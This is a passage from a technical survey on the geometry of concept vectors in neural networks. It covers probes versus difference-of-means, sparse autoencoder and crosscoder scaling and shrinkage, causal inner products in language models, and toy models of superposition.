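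Pahde and colleagues compared filters with patterns in image classifiers, using images whose concepts they controlled. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. This let them make pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They treated the difference between the two activations as the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of one classifier, VGG16, patterns were closer to this direction than filters were, while filters separated the classes better. The first result is nearly true by construction, because the "true" direction was itself a difference between activations with and without the concept.

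In their other, more informative test, they retrained classifiers to stop relying on the timestamp, using either kind of vector to specify what to avoid. Before retraining, a standard attribution method placed 62 per cent of the image evidence for VGG16's predictions on the timestamp. Retraining with a pattern reduced this share to 26 per cent, while retraining with filters reduced it only to between 54 and 60 per cent. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern lowered the share by just two or three percentage points. Patterns therefore work better for this purpose, but how much better depends heavily on the network.

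Marks and Tegmark tested whether vectors for truth could make a language model treat false statements as true. They computed the vectors from statements about which country a city is in, then added them to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, which is from the same family as Braun's model, as it judged statements about the meaning of Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model rates false statements as highly as true ones, the difference-of-means vector scored 0.77 and the logistic probe's vector scored 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

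Some of the gap in the smaller model may come from length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement produced the probe score of the average true one. For a logistic probe, this rule gives a step of length δ·ŵ, the length of the difference of means δ times the cosine of the angle between δ and the probe's weight vector w. The step is therefore shorter than δ unless the two directions coincide. In the example with correlated noise, it would be 0.74 instead of 1, and at an angle of 80 degrees it would be 0.17. A comparison at equal length would show how much of the gap is due to direction.

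Filters, such as a probe's weight vector, are usually the better choice for detecting a concept. In the RAPTOR experiments, across six language models and six concepts, the tuned probe was on average 7 percentage points more accurate than a difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the two kinds of vector almost identical with 10 training examples and clearly different with 50, presumably because a probe can't learn enough about the noise from only 10 examples to exploit it.

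### What to read instead of the length

The product w·δ is easier to interpret than either length. It is the difference between the two classes' average scores, in logits, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Rescaling the activations does not change it, as the tenfold stretch showed. In the Gaussian case it equals the square of the discriminability index d′, measured along w, so a value of 4 corresponds to a d′ of 2 and an accuracy of 84 per cent.

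However, w·δ doubles whenever w doubles, so on separable data it is as arbitrary as the length. We can fix the scale with held-out examples, which were not used in training, by keeping the direction of w and choosing the multiplier and offset that minimize the logistic loss on those examples. If the probe is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the held-out activations to which it gives a probability of about 90 per cent contain the concept. The multiplier is finite unless the held-out classes are perfectly separable as well.

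A probe might classify all its training examples correctly but only 81 per cent of new ones, like the average probe in ResNet50. If every activation lay at distance 1 from the boundary, calibration would give w a length of ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45, whatever its length after training. One can then compare w·δ across probes and layers, where w is the calibrated vector and δ is the difference between the class means on held-out examples.

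Even a calibrated w·δ measures how well a probe separates two sets of examples, and the probe may separate them without relying on the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this by collecting images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing an object, then training a second probe with those images as the positive examples. None of the second probe's training images contained the object, yet it detected the object with 74 per cent accuracy on average, against 81 per cent for the original. The mean cosine between the two probes' vectors was 0.62. A probe for cars, for instance, responded to roads and vegetation, and such scenery adds to w·δ just as the car does.

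In a hard-margin support vector machine, the length of w has a direct geometric meaning. This kind of probe finds the boundary with the widest gap between perfectly separable classes. In its standard scaling, the examples closest to the boundary have scores of 1 and −1. Their distance from the boundary, called the margin, is then 1/‖w‖, and the full gap is 2/‖w‖ wide. If the closest examples are 3 units away, w has length of about 0.33, and if they are half a unit away, it has length 2. A longer vector here means that the classes are closer together, whereas one would expect them to be farther apart if length measured the strength of a concept.

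Most concept vectors from support vector machines come from the soft-margin version, which allows some errors but penalizes them. In this version, 1/‖w‖ depends on the penalty and may not equal the distance from the boundary to any example. For any probe that separates its training data, the margin is still the smallest distance from a training example to the boundary, which is the smallest value of |w·x + b|/‖w‖ over the training examples x.

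Like the length of a difference of means, a margin has a noise floor. If 100 activations of length R are perpendicular to one another and half of them get a positive label at random, the widest possible margin is R/√100, a tenth of their length. Refitting the probe with shuffled labels gives the noise floor for real activations, and a concept's margin is evidence of a real difference only if it is clearly wider than this floor.

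## The length of vectors in sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of its dictionary vectors:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The dictionary vectors dᵢ and the offset b are the same for every input. The coefficients fᵢ vary with the input, are never negative, and are mostly zero. To calculate a coefficient, the autoencoder multiplies the activation by a set of encoder weights, adds a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. If d₁ is the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, f₁ should be positive only where the text involves the bridge.

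The autoencoder's output depends on each coefficient fᵢ and its vector dᵢ only through their product fᵢdᵢ. A coefficient of 4 with the vector (0.3, 0.4) adds (1.2, 1.6) to the output, and so does a coefficient of 0.4 with the vector (3, 4). So if the encoder weights and bias for one coefficient are multiplied by a positive number c and its vector is divided by c, the vector's length changes but the output stays the same. Rescaling a probe's vector, by contrast, changes the probabilities it predicts.

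### Conventions that fix the length

This freedom causes a problem with the sparsity penalty used in training. The usual loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the coefficients and pushes most of them to zero. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the vectors can make this penalty arbitrarily small. In the example, replacing the coefficient 4 with 0.4 and making the vector ten times longer cuts the penalty to a tenth, but the contribution is no sparser.

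One remedy is to keep every dictionary vector at length 1. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, rescales the vectors after every training step, so that all the scale is in the coefficients. The example then has d = (0.6, 0.8) and f = 2. Because ‖d‖ is now 1 for every concept, it carries no information about any of them.

The other remedy is to multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its vector, which gives λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …). The penalty now depends on the length of the contribution, which is 2 in every version of the example. Dictionaries trained this way contain vectors of different lengths, but the longer ones aren't necessarily more important. The loss depends on f and ‖d‖ only through their product, so the length a vector ends up with depends on where training started and how the optimiser moved.

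Some autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients for each input. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) notes that rescaling can't get around this constraint. The constraint doesn't give the length of a vector a meaning either.

Anyone using a vector from a dictionary should therefore check whether all the vectors have length 1. If they don't, one can divide each vector by its length and multiply its encoder weights and bias by that length, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does after training. The coefficient is then the length of the concept's contribution to an activation, and its average or maximum over many inputs is a better measure of the concept's size than ‖d‖. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that without this step, the same steering coefficient may not be an equal intervention in two dictionaries.

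### Why an L1 penalty makes coefficients too small

Even with unit-length vectors, the coefficients from an L1 autoencoder are biased. Take an activation that consists of a single concept, h = x·d, where d has length 1. The loss is

(x − f)² + λf

which is lowest at f = x − λ/2, or at zero if x is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of size 5 gets a coefficient of 4.5, one of size 1 gets 0.5, and one of size 0.5 disappears. This effect is called shrinkage. Every concept loses the same amount here, so weak concepts lose the largest share.

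*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured shrinkage by calculating how far to scale up the reconstructions to minimise their error. Reconstructions from ordinary L1 autoencoders were too short, and the problem got worse as λ increased. The paper's gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a concept is present and how large it is, showed almost no shrinkage.

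*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested the cause more directly. It kept the dictionary and the set of nonzero coefficients fixed, then adjusted only their sizes to reduce the reconstruction error. The coefficients of an L1 autoencoder rose by nearly a quarter on average. Those of a top-k autoencoder did not change on average, as expected, since its training does not penalize their size.

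### A toy model in which length has a meaning

The length of a feature's vector does mean something in one well-known case. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The features xᵢ are numbers between 0 and 1, and the network stores them as the vector h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. To recover feature i, it takes the inner product of h with the same vector Wᵢ, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero.

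If only feature i is active, this inner product is ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ. With a bias of zero, the network's output equals xᵢ if and only if Wᵢ has length 1, and doubling Wᵢ would quadruple the output. The length is fixed here because the network uses the same vector to write and read the feature, and because the experimenters chose the scale of xᵢ.

In one experiment, the network had five dimensions and 20 features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, the five most important ones got perpendicular vectors of length about 1, and the rest got vectors of length about 0. When the features were rarely active, the network represented more than five of them, using vectors that were not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. The length ‖Wᵢ‖ shows whether the network represents feature i, and later work has relied on this. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025)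 found that lengths clustered around 0 and 1 in toy models with 1,000 features, with more frequent features tending to have longer vectors. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) counts the represented features from the lengths alone.

To find out whether a feature has a dimension to itself, one also needs the angles. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

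where Ŵᵢ is the direction of Wᵢ and the sum includes j = i. For example, let W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1, 0) and W₃ = (0, 1). All three have length 1. But W₁ and W₂ share a line, so each has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, while W₃ has a dimensionality of 1. If W₂ shrinks to (−0.5, 0), its own dimensionality falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and that of W₁ rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8, although W₁ has not changed.

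The two features on the shared line have the same denominator, 1.25, so their dimensionalities are proportional to their squared lengths. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves a general version of this for toy models whose features use up all the available dimensions. In these models, dimensionality is proportional to squared length within each group of features that share a subspace, but the constant of proportionality depends on how the other vectors are arranged.

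Even in the toy model, length depends partly on angles. When five features share two dimensions, they form a pentagon, and each feature slightly activates its neighbours. The network learns a negative bias to counter this interference, and makes the vectors longer to compensate for the bias. For instance, with a bias of −0.21, a feature with the value 1 is recovered exactly when its vector has length 1.1.

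These measures don't apply to the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. For a real language model, we have no list of true features with a known scale, and a dictionary vector may have length 1 only because of the convention used in training. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings would generalise to real networks.

### Relative length in crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary in which relative lengths survive the scale ambiguity. A crosscoder can describe two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model that developers made from it by further training, or fine-tuning. Each entry in the dictionary has one coefficient but two vectors:

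h_base ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ,base  and  h_chat ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ,chat

(leaving out the offsets). Dividing fᵢ by c now means multiplying both vectors by c, so the ratio of their lengths stays the same. If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base model's vector should have length zero.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths formed three clear clusters, one of entries shared by both models and two of entries specific to one model. The model-specific clusters had between four and five thousand entries each. The researchers called these results very preliminary and couldn't immediately interpret most of the model-specific entries. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found the same three clusters in the much smaller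 Gemma 2 2B.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined whether the clusters mean what they seem to mean. They express relative length as a score between 0 and 1:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

An entry scores 0.5 if its base and chat vectors are equally long. It counts as "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means that the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector. The score also depends on the overall scale of each model's activations. These were larger in the chat model, which pushed the scores of shared entries slightly above 0.5.

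### How the penalty creates chat-only entries

The L1 penalty for a crosscoder is λ times the sum of fᵢ(‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,chat‖). Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that adding the two lengths separately encourages entries exclusive to one model. If the chat vector has length 3 and the base vector 0.4, removing the base vector lowers the sum from 3.4 to 3. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, that length would fall only from 3.03 to 3.

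Minder and colleagues identify two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 0.7 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.5 to the base model's. With λ = 1, the penalty shortens each by 0.5, as it did in the sparse autoencoder, leaving lengths of 0.2 and 0. The score should be 0.64, but it is 1, the score of a concept absent from the base model.

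In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only entry and a base-only entry. If both have the same coefficient f as a single shared entry would, they incur the same total penalty, λf‖d_chat‖ + λf‖d_base‖, and reconstruct both activations equally well. The loss therefore does not favour keeping the concept in one entry. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only entry whose vectors had a cosine above 0.9. About 60 per cent of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so some of them may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept.

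### Checking against the other model's activations

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take an entry's chat vector and coefficients and find the multiplier β that best fits them to the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the example of complete shrinkage, the ratio is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, so it recovers the concept that the relative length had missed. The best multiplier is

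β = Σ f(x) d·h(x) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²)

where the sums run over inputs x. The inner product d·h(x) makes this a measure of projection, so the check uses the angles between the vector and the activations as well as lengths.

Researchers can also distinguish complete shrinkage from decoupling by fitting the entry separately to the reconstruction of the base activation and to the reconstruction error. A concept lost to complete shrinkage appears in the error, while a decoupled concept appears in the reconstruction because other entries have supplied it.

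The proposed correction is to train the crosscoder without the L1 penalty, which could shrink a useful base vector to zero. A BatchTopK crosscoder instead keeps only the entries with the largest values of f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a shared concept then uses two of the limited places instead of one.

For the main comparison, they trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 entries, with about 100 active per input. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, an entry counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

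| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive by length | of which false | BatchTopK: exclusive by length | of which false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

Under the L1 penalty, between half and nearly all of the entries that looked exclusive were not actually exclusive. The zeros in the last two rows also don't rule out traces of fine-tuning, because a cutoff on relative length may miss them. For example, the BatchTopK crosscoder for the medical model had no entry with a score of 0.9 or more, but 55 entries had ratios below 0.4.

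A second experiment tested whether the entries affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 entries with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and split them into a higher and a lower half. They added the chat contributions of each half to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output probabilities were from the real chat model's. For BatchTopK, adding the higher half closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens of the answer, while the lower half closed 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half. Ranking the L1 entries by the fitted ratios did identify the influential ones, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful entries, but their relative lengths didn't show which they were.

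BatchTopK is biased toward shared entries, so the crosscoder may miss some exclusive concepts. For example, a shared entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of the two models is selected before an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting entries separately for each model, but this increased decoupling and didn't yield any more entries that passed their checks. They studied only the middle layers of small models, and their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

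Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive entries were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. A shared entry can reduce the error in both models, so when the number of entries is limited, training favours exclusive entries that cover more contexts. The researchers kept the L1 penalty but forced 10,000 of about 250,000 entries to have identical vectors in both models, and applied only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty to these. Most of the remaining exclusive entries then became interpretable.

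*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant for models with narrow fine-tuning, still describes relative length as the standard way to judge, after training, whether an entry is exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that vectors in standard crosscoders practically never have a length of exactly zero, and it assigns some entries to one model from the start by fixing the other model's vector at zero. This removes the need for a cutoff, but because the zero is a design choice, it can't count as evidence that the other model lacks the concept. That evidence has to come from the other model's activations, for example from the fitted ratio.

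## How the choice of inner product sets both lengths and angles

The lengths and cosines in the previous sections mostly relied on the Euclidean inner product. A different one would change lengths and angles together. To see why, expand the squared lengths of u + v and u − v, writing ⟨u, v⟩ for whichever inner product is in use:

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2⟨u, v⟩

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2⟨u, v⟩

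Subtracting the second line from the first and dividing by four gives

⟨u, v⟩ = (‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖²)/4

The polarisation identity lets anyone who knows the length of every vector calculate every inner product, and therefore every angle. The lengths of u and v alone are not enough to find the angle between them. If those lengths are 3 and 1, u + v can have any length from 2 to 4, depending on the angle.

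The length of a single concept vector is therefore separate from its angles with other vectors, but the rule that assigns lengths to all vectors also fixes all the angles. Conversely, the angles determine all lengths up to one common factor, because if u and v are perpendicular, the tangent of the angle between u and u + v is ‖v‖/‖u‖.

For example, we can compare two inner products on the vectors u = (3, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1). One is the Euclidean inner product, and the other multiplies the product of the first entries by 1/9 and the product of the second entries by 4 before adding them.

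| | Euclidean | Weights (1/9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of u | 3 | 1 |
| Length of v | 1 | 2 |
| Length of w | 1.41 | 2.03 |
| Cosine of u and v | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of u and w | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Cosine of v and w | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Under the weights, u goes from three times as long as v to half as long, and w turns from halfway between them to nearly parallel to v. The polarisation identity gives the angle between u and w from lengths alone. The weighted squared lengths of u + w = (4, 1) and u − w = (2, −1) are 5.78 and 4.44. A quarter of the difference is the inner product of u and w, 0.33, and dividing it by the product of their weighted lengths gives the cosine of the angle, 0.16.

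Using these weights is the same as multiplying the first coordinate by 1/3 and the second by 2, then measuring Euclidean lengths and angles. In general, an inner product has the form xᵀMy, where the matrix M may also mix coordinates.

### Why the output of a model does not settle the choice

A language model has an unembedding vector γ for each token in its vocabulary. It scores each token as a possible next token by calculating h·γ, where h is the activation after the last layer. The probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores.

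Suppose the final activation is h = (1, 2) and a word has the unembedding vector γ = (3, 0), so that its score is 3. If we multiply the two coordinates of every unembedding vector by 1/3 and 2, and those of every final activation by 3 and 1/2, then γ becomes (1, 0) and h becomes (3, 1). The word's score is still 3, and all other scores are unchanged too, so the model behaves exactly as before. But the Euclidean lengths of its vectors and the angles between them have changed.

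Park and colleagues show that any invertible change of coordinates for the unembedding vectors leaves the model's probabilities the same, as long as the activations undergo the matching inverse change. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector also preserves the probabilities, because it changes every word's score by the same amount. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't favour any inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same freedom to put words and contexts into one shared space.

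Yao and colleagues distinguish versions of the linear representation hypothesis by which representations each version treats as equivalent. Euclidean length has no meaning in a version that treats all representations with the same output probabilities as equivalent. However, this argument covers only the multiplication by the unembedding vectors. Normalisation inside the network rescales activations by their Euclidean length, which distinguishes that length from other possible measures.

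### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues use meaning to choose an inner product. They require the vectors of causally separable concepts to be perpendicular, and they call an inner product that meets this requirement causal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all the combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable.

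The concept vectors here are differences between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king" or "actress" minus "actor". As in directional linearity, the differences for one concept must share a direction but can differ in length.

The requirement is useful for steering. To make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds between "king" and "roi", we need to add to h a vector whose ordinary inner product is positive with the gender vector and zero with the language vector. The gender vector itself may have a nonzero inner product with the language vector. Park and colleagues prove that multiplying the gender vector by the matrix M of a causal inner product gives a vector that meets both conditions.

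Finding M from concept vectors directly would take far too many concepts, so they estimate it from the vocabulary. They assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words picked at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a woman. If C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, one causal inner product is then

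⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y

The steering vector for a concept v is C⁻¹v, which has the same form as the weight vector of a Gaussian probe.

Under this inner product, length is measured relative to the spread of the vocabulary. If the two coordinates of the unembedding vectors are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1/2, then C⁻¹ has the weights 1/9 and 4 from the table. The vector u = (3, 0) has length 1 because it extends one standard deviation along the first coordinate, and v = (0, 1) has length 2 because it extends two standard deviations along the second. The average squared distance of a word from the centre of the vocabulary equals the number of dimensions, whatever the model has learned. LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical word is about 64 units from the centre.

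### What the causal requirement leaves open

Causal separability determines which concept vectors are perpendicular, but not how long they are. In the table, u and v are perpendicular under both inner products, so if they stand for separable concepts, both inner products are causal. Which vector is longer still depends on the inner product, and so do the angles that any mix of u and v, such as w, makes with them.

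In a space with d dimensions, M has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and a full set of d separable concepts imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. This leaves d numbers undetermined, one scale for each concept. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these scales. They use C⁻¹ because it is simple, and then scale every concept vector to length 1. We therefore can't use their theory to determine whether the model represents gender more strongly than language.

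Scaling v to length 1 makes the steering coefficient α easy to interpret. Adding αC⁻¹v to the final activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by α times the causal projection of "queen" minus "king" on v. If this projection is 20, a coefficient of 0.4 adds 8 to the log-odds. In LLaMA-2-7B, a coefficient of 0.2 was enough to change the most likely word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen".

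Park and colleagues tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in the same model, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translations. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the word pairs shared a direction much more than random pairs did. Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under it.

Many concept directions were also nearly perpendicular under the Euclidean inner product, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that initialisation or training may have kept the unembedding vectors spread similarly in all directions. But the direction from frequent to infrequent words had large Euclidean inner products with many unrelated concepts, and these became much smaller under the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, the Euclidean inner products did not reflect meaning, while the causal ones still did.

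This theory applies only to the last layer. Most steering vectors come from middle layers, where many further computations separate the activation from the vocabulary. Park and colleagues leave open how to extend the causal inner product to those layers, and Lee and colleagues warn against using the results to justify claims about middle layers.

### Concept vectors with a definite length

In their later work on hierarchical concepts, Park and colleagues assign a vector with a definite length to a concept without an opposite, such as being an animal. They use coordinates in which the causal inner product is the Euclidean one.

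Suppose that adding a vector to the final activation makes animal words more likely without changing anything else. The odds between "dog" and "cat" must stay the same, so the scores of all animal words must rise by the same amount. Likewise, the scores of all other words must change by a common amount. All animal words therefore have the same projection on the vector's direction, and all other words share a second value. Adding a constant vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change the model's output probabilities, so we can shift the origin to make this second value zero. The length of the concept vector is then b, the projection of the animal words.

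The length b is the gap between animal words and all other words along the concept's direction. It resembles the length of a difference of means, except that the examples are words in the vocabulary and the unit is the vocabulary's spread. The projections of real words do not take exactly two values, so the method estimates the length by finding a direction on which the animal words' projections are large and consistent, then averaging those projections.

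In the exact theory, the choice of C⁻¹ also determines what b must be. It makes the variance of the vocabulary equal to 1 in every direction. If a share p of all words are animal words with projection b and the rest have projection 0, their variance is b²p(1 − p). Setting this to 1 gives

b = 1/√(p(1 − p))

If 1 per cent of the vocabulary is animal words and a quarter of those are mammal words, the animal vector has length 10 and the mammal vector has length 20. The concept with fewer words gets the longer vector, regardless of how important either concept is to the model.

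For real words, the formula gives an upper limit on the gap between the two groups' average projections. The ratio of the measured gap to this limit is more informative than the length itself. Its square is the share of the variance along that direction that category membership explains. If the limit is 10 and the measured gap is 5, membership explains 25 per cent of the variance.

The theory also relates these lengths to angles. If one concept is a special case of another, as mammal is of animal, the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to the vector of the broader concept. By Pythagoras' theorem, the mammal vector must be longer than the animal vector, and the cosine of the angle between them equals the shorter length divided by the longer. If the lengths are 10 and 20, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. Park and colleagues tested these relationships on Gemma and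 LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories.

### Right angles between made-up concepts

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Golechha and Nandi made this observation in 2024. According to Lee and colleagues, it weakened the evidence for the causal inner product, because a near-zero cosine between the vectors of two separable concepts may only mean that the vectors are unrelated.

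*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* extends the criticism to hierarchical concepts. Rescaling by the covariance matrix, which statisticians call whitening, pushes the vectors of different words towards right angles. If a model has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make these vectors exactly perpendicular, and the predicted relationships then hold for any choice of categories.

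The critics illustrate this with a vocabulary of six letters. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and call the letter a a "lant". Suppose the letters have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. The rule for concept vectors then gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) for blegg and (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for lant. Their difference is perpendicular to the blegg vector, as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. The vectors for these meaningless concepts have lengths 0.58 and 1, each equal to one divided by the square root of the number of letters in the category.

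Gemma-2B has far more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its word vectors perpendicular. The critics ran the original code on this model with new categories. They found similar right angles for categories of random words, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and also when they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

Words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values. This result is less damaging to the theory than the others because, under the theory, all words outside a category have a value of zero, including the category's opposites. But it does mean that we shouldn't expect subtracting the sadness vector to produce joy.

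Kiho Park replied that the work was about hierarchies of meaning, whereas the critics' hierarchies were only sets inside other sets. The vectors for animals and mammals are estimated from many of the same words, and this overlap alone could produce the right angle. The researchers therefore split the words so that the overlap no longer affected the estimates. The right angles then remained with the original unembedding vectors but disappeared with shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the trained model's geometry reflects the hierarchy, but it doesn't make the lengths more meaningful, since they still depend on C⁻¹ and on the size of each category.

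*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust, but attributes it to how often words appear near one another in text. On this account, the geometry doesn't require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular.

Perpendicularity alone is weak evidence for an inner product, because any set of linearly independent vectors is perpendicular under some inner product. Park and colleagues avoid some of this circularity by estimating C from the whole vocabulary instead of from their 27 concepts. A better test is whether related concepts have large inner products. The change from English to French had large causal inner products with the changes from French to German and from French to Spanish, but small Euclidean ones. If English, French and German had perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine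 between French minus English and German minus French would be −0.5, because French appears in both with opposite signs. Unrelated vectors would not produce such a value, though French words that appear in both lists of pairs could contribute to it.

### Concepts as unit vectors

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, take the opposite approach to length and define a binary concept as a vector of length 1. They wanted to cover concepts such as truthfulness, which no pair of single words captures. Word pairs can also be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are neighbouring playing cards too.

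Their method starts from differences between activations on contrasting prompts, like the Δᵢ of a difference-of-means vector. It divides each difference by its length, so that long differences count no more than short ones, then adds the results and scales the sum to length 1. The length of the average of the normalised differences equals their directional agreement, so the scaling removes the last information that length contained.

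An inner product is still necessary to normalise the differences. Nguyen and Leng try the Euclidean one and one based on Park's. For activations, the matrix is C instead of C⁻¹, because activations undergo the inverse change of coordinates. The length of an activation difference Δ is then

√(ΔᵀCΔ)

This length is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the change in each word's score when Δ is added to the final activation. In the two-dimensional example, C has the weights 9 and 1/4, so the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) have lengths 3 and 0.5. Their Euclidean lengths are equal, but adding the first changes the scores six times as much. Unlike the Euclidean length, this length measures an effect on the output, but only at the last layer.

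In LLaMA-2 chat models, the two inner products gave concept directions very close to each other and to the ordinary difference of means. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the spread of the unembedding vectors, which was similar in most directions. But in their method, the inner product affects only how much weight each difference gets in the sum, so two inner products can produce nearly the same concept direction and still give different angles between it and another concept.

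### How limits on length constrain angles

Lengths can also constrain angles when the inner product stays Euclidean. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies a layer that represents each feature i with a vector aᵢ and reads it with a possibly different vector bᵢ. The activation is the sum of the vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To read the features accurately, bᵢ·aᵢ must be close to 1, and bᵢ·aⱼ must be close to 0 for every other feature j. The vectors aᵢ and aⱼ don't have to be perpendicular.

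Their Proposition 9 shows how strange the angles can become without limits on length. Take the four-dimensional vectors

a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0)

b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3)

Both features can be read perfectly, since b₁·a₁ = b₂·a₂ = 1 and b₁·a₂ = b₂·a₁ = 0. But the cosine between a₁ and b₁ is 0.1, so the vector that represents the feature and the one that reads it are almost perpendicular. The cosine between a₁ and a₂ is 0.9, although the features are unrelated. The large third entries of a₁ and a₂ don't affect the readings because the third entries of b₁ and b₂ are zero.

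All four vectors have length 3.2. To lower the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ to δ, the construction needs vectors of length about 1/√δ, which is 10 for a cosine of 0.01. With many features, the longer vectors also amplify interference between them, so keeping the reading accurate requires more dimensions.

Proposition 11 gives the corresponding limit. Suppose that the reading error is at most ε and that no vector is longer than L. Since bᵢ·aᵢ must be at least 1 − ε, and an inner product is the two lengths times the cosine,

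cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) ≥ (1 − ε)/L²

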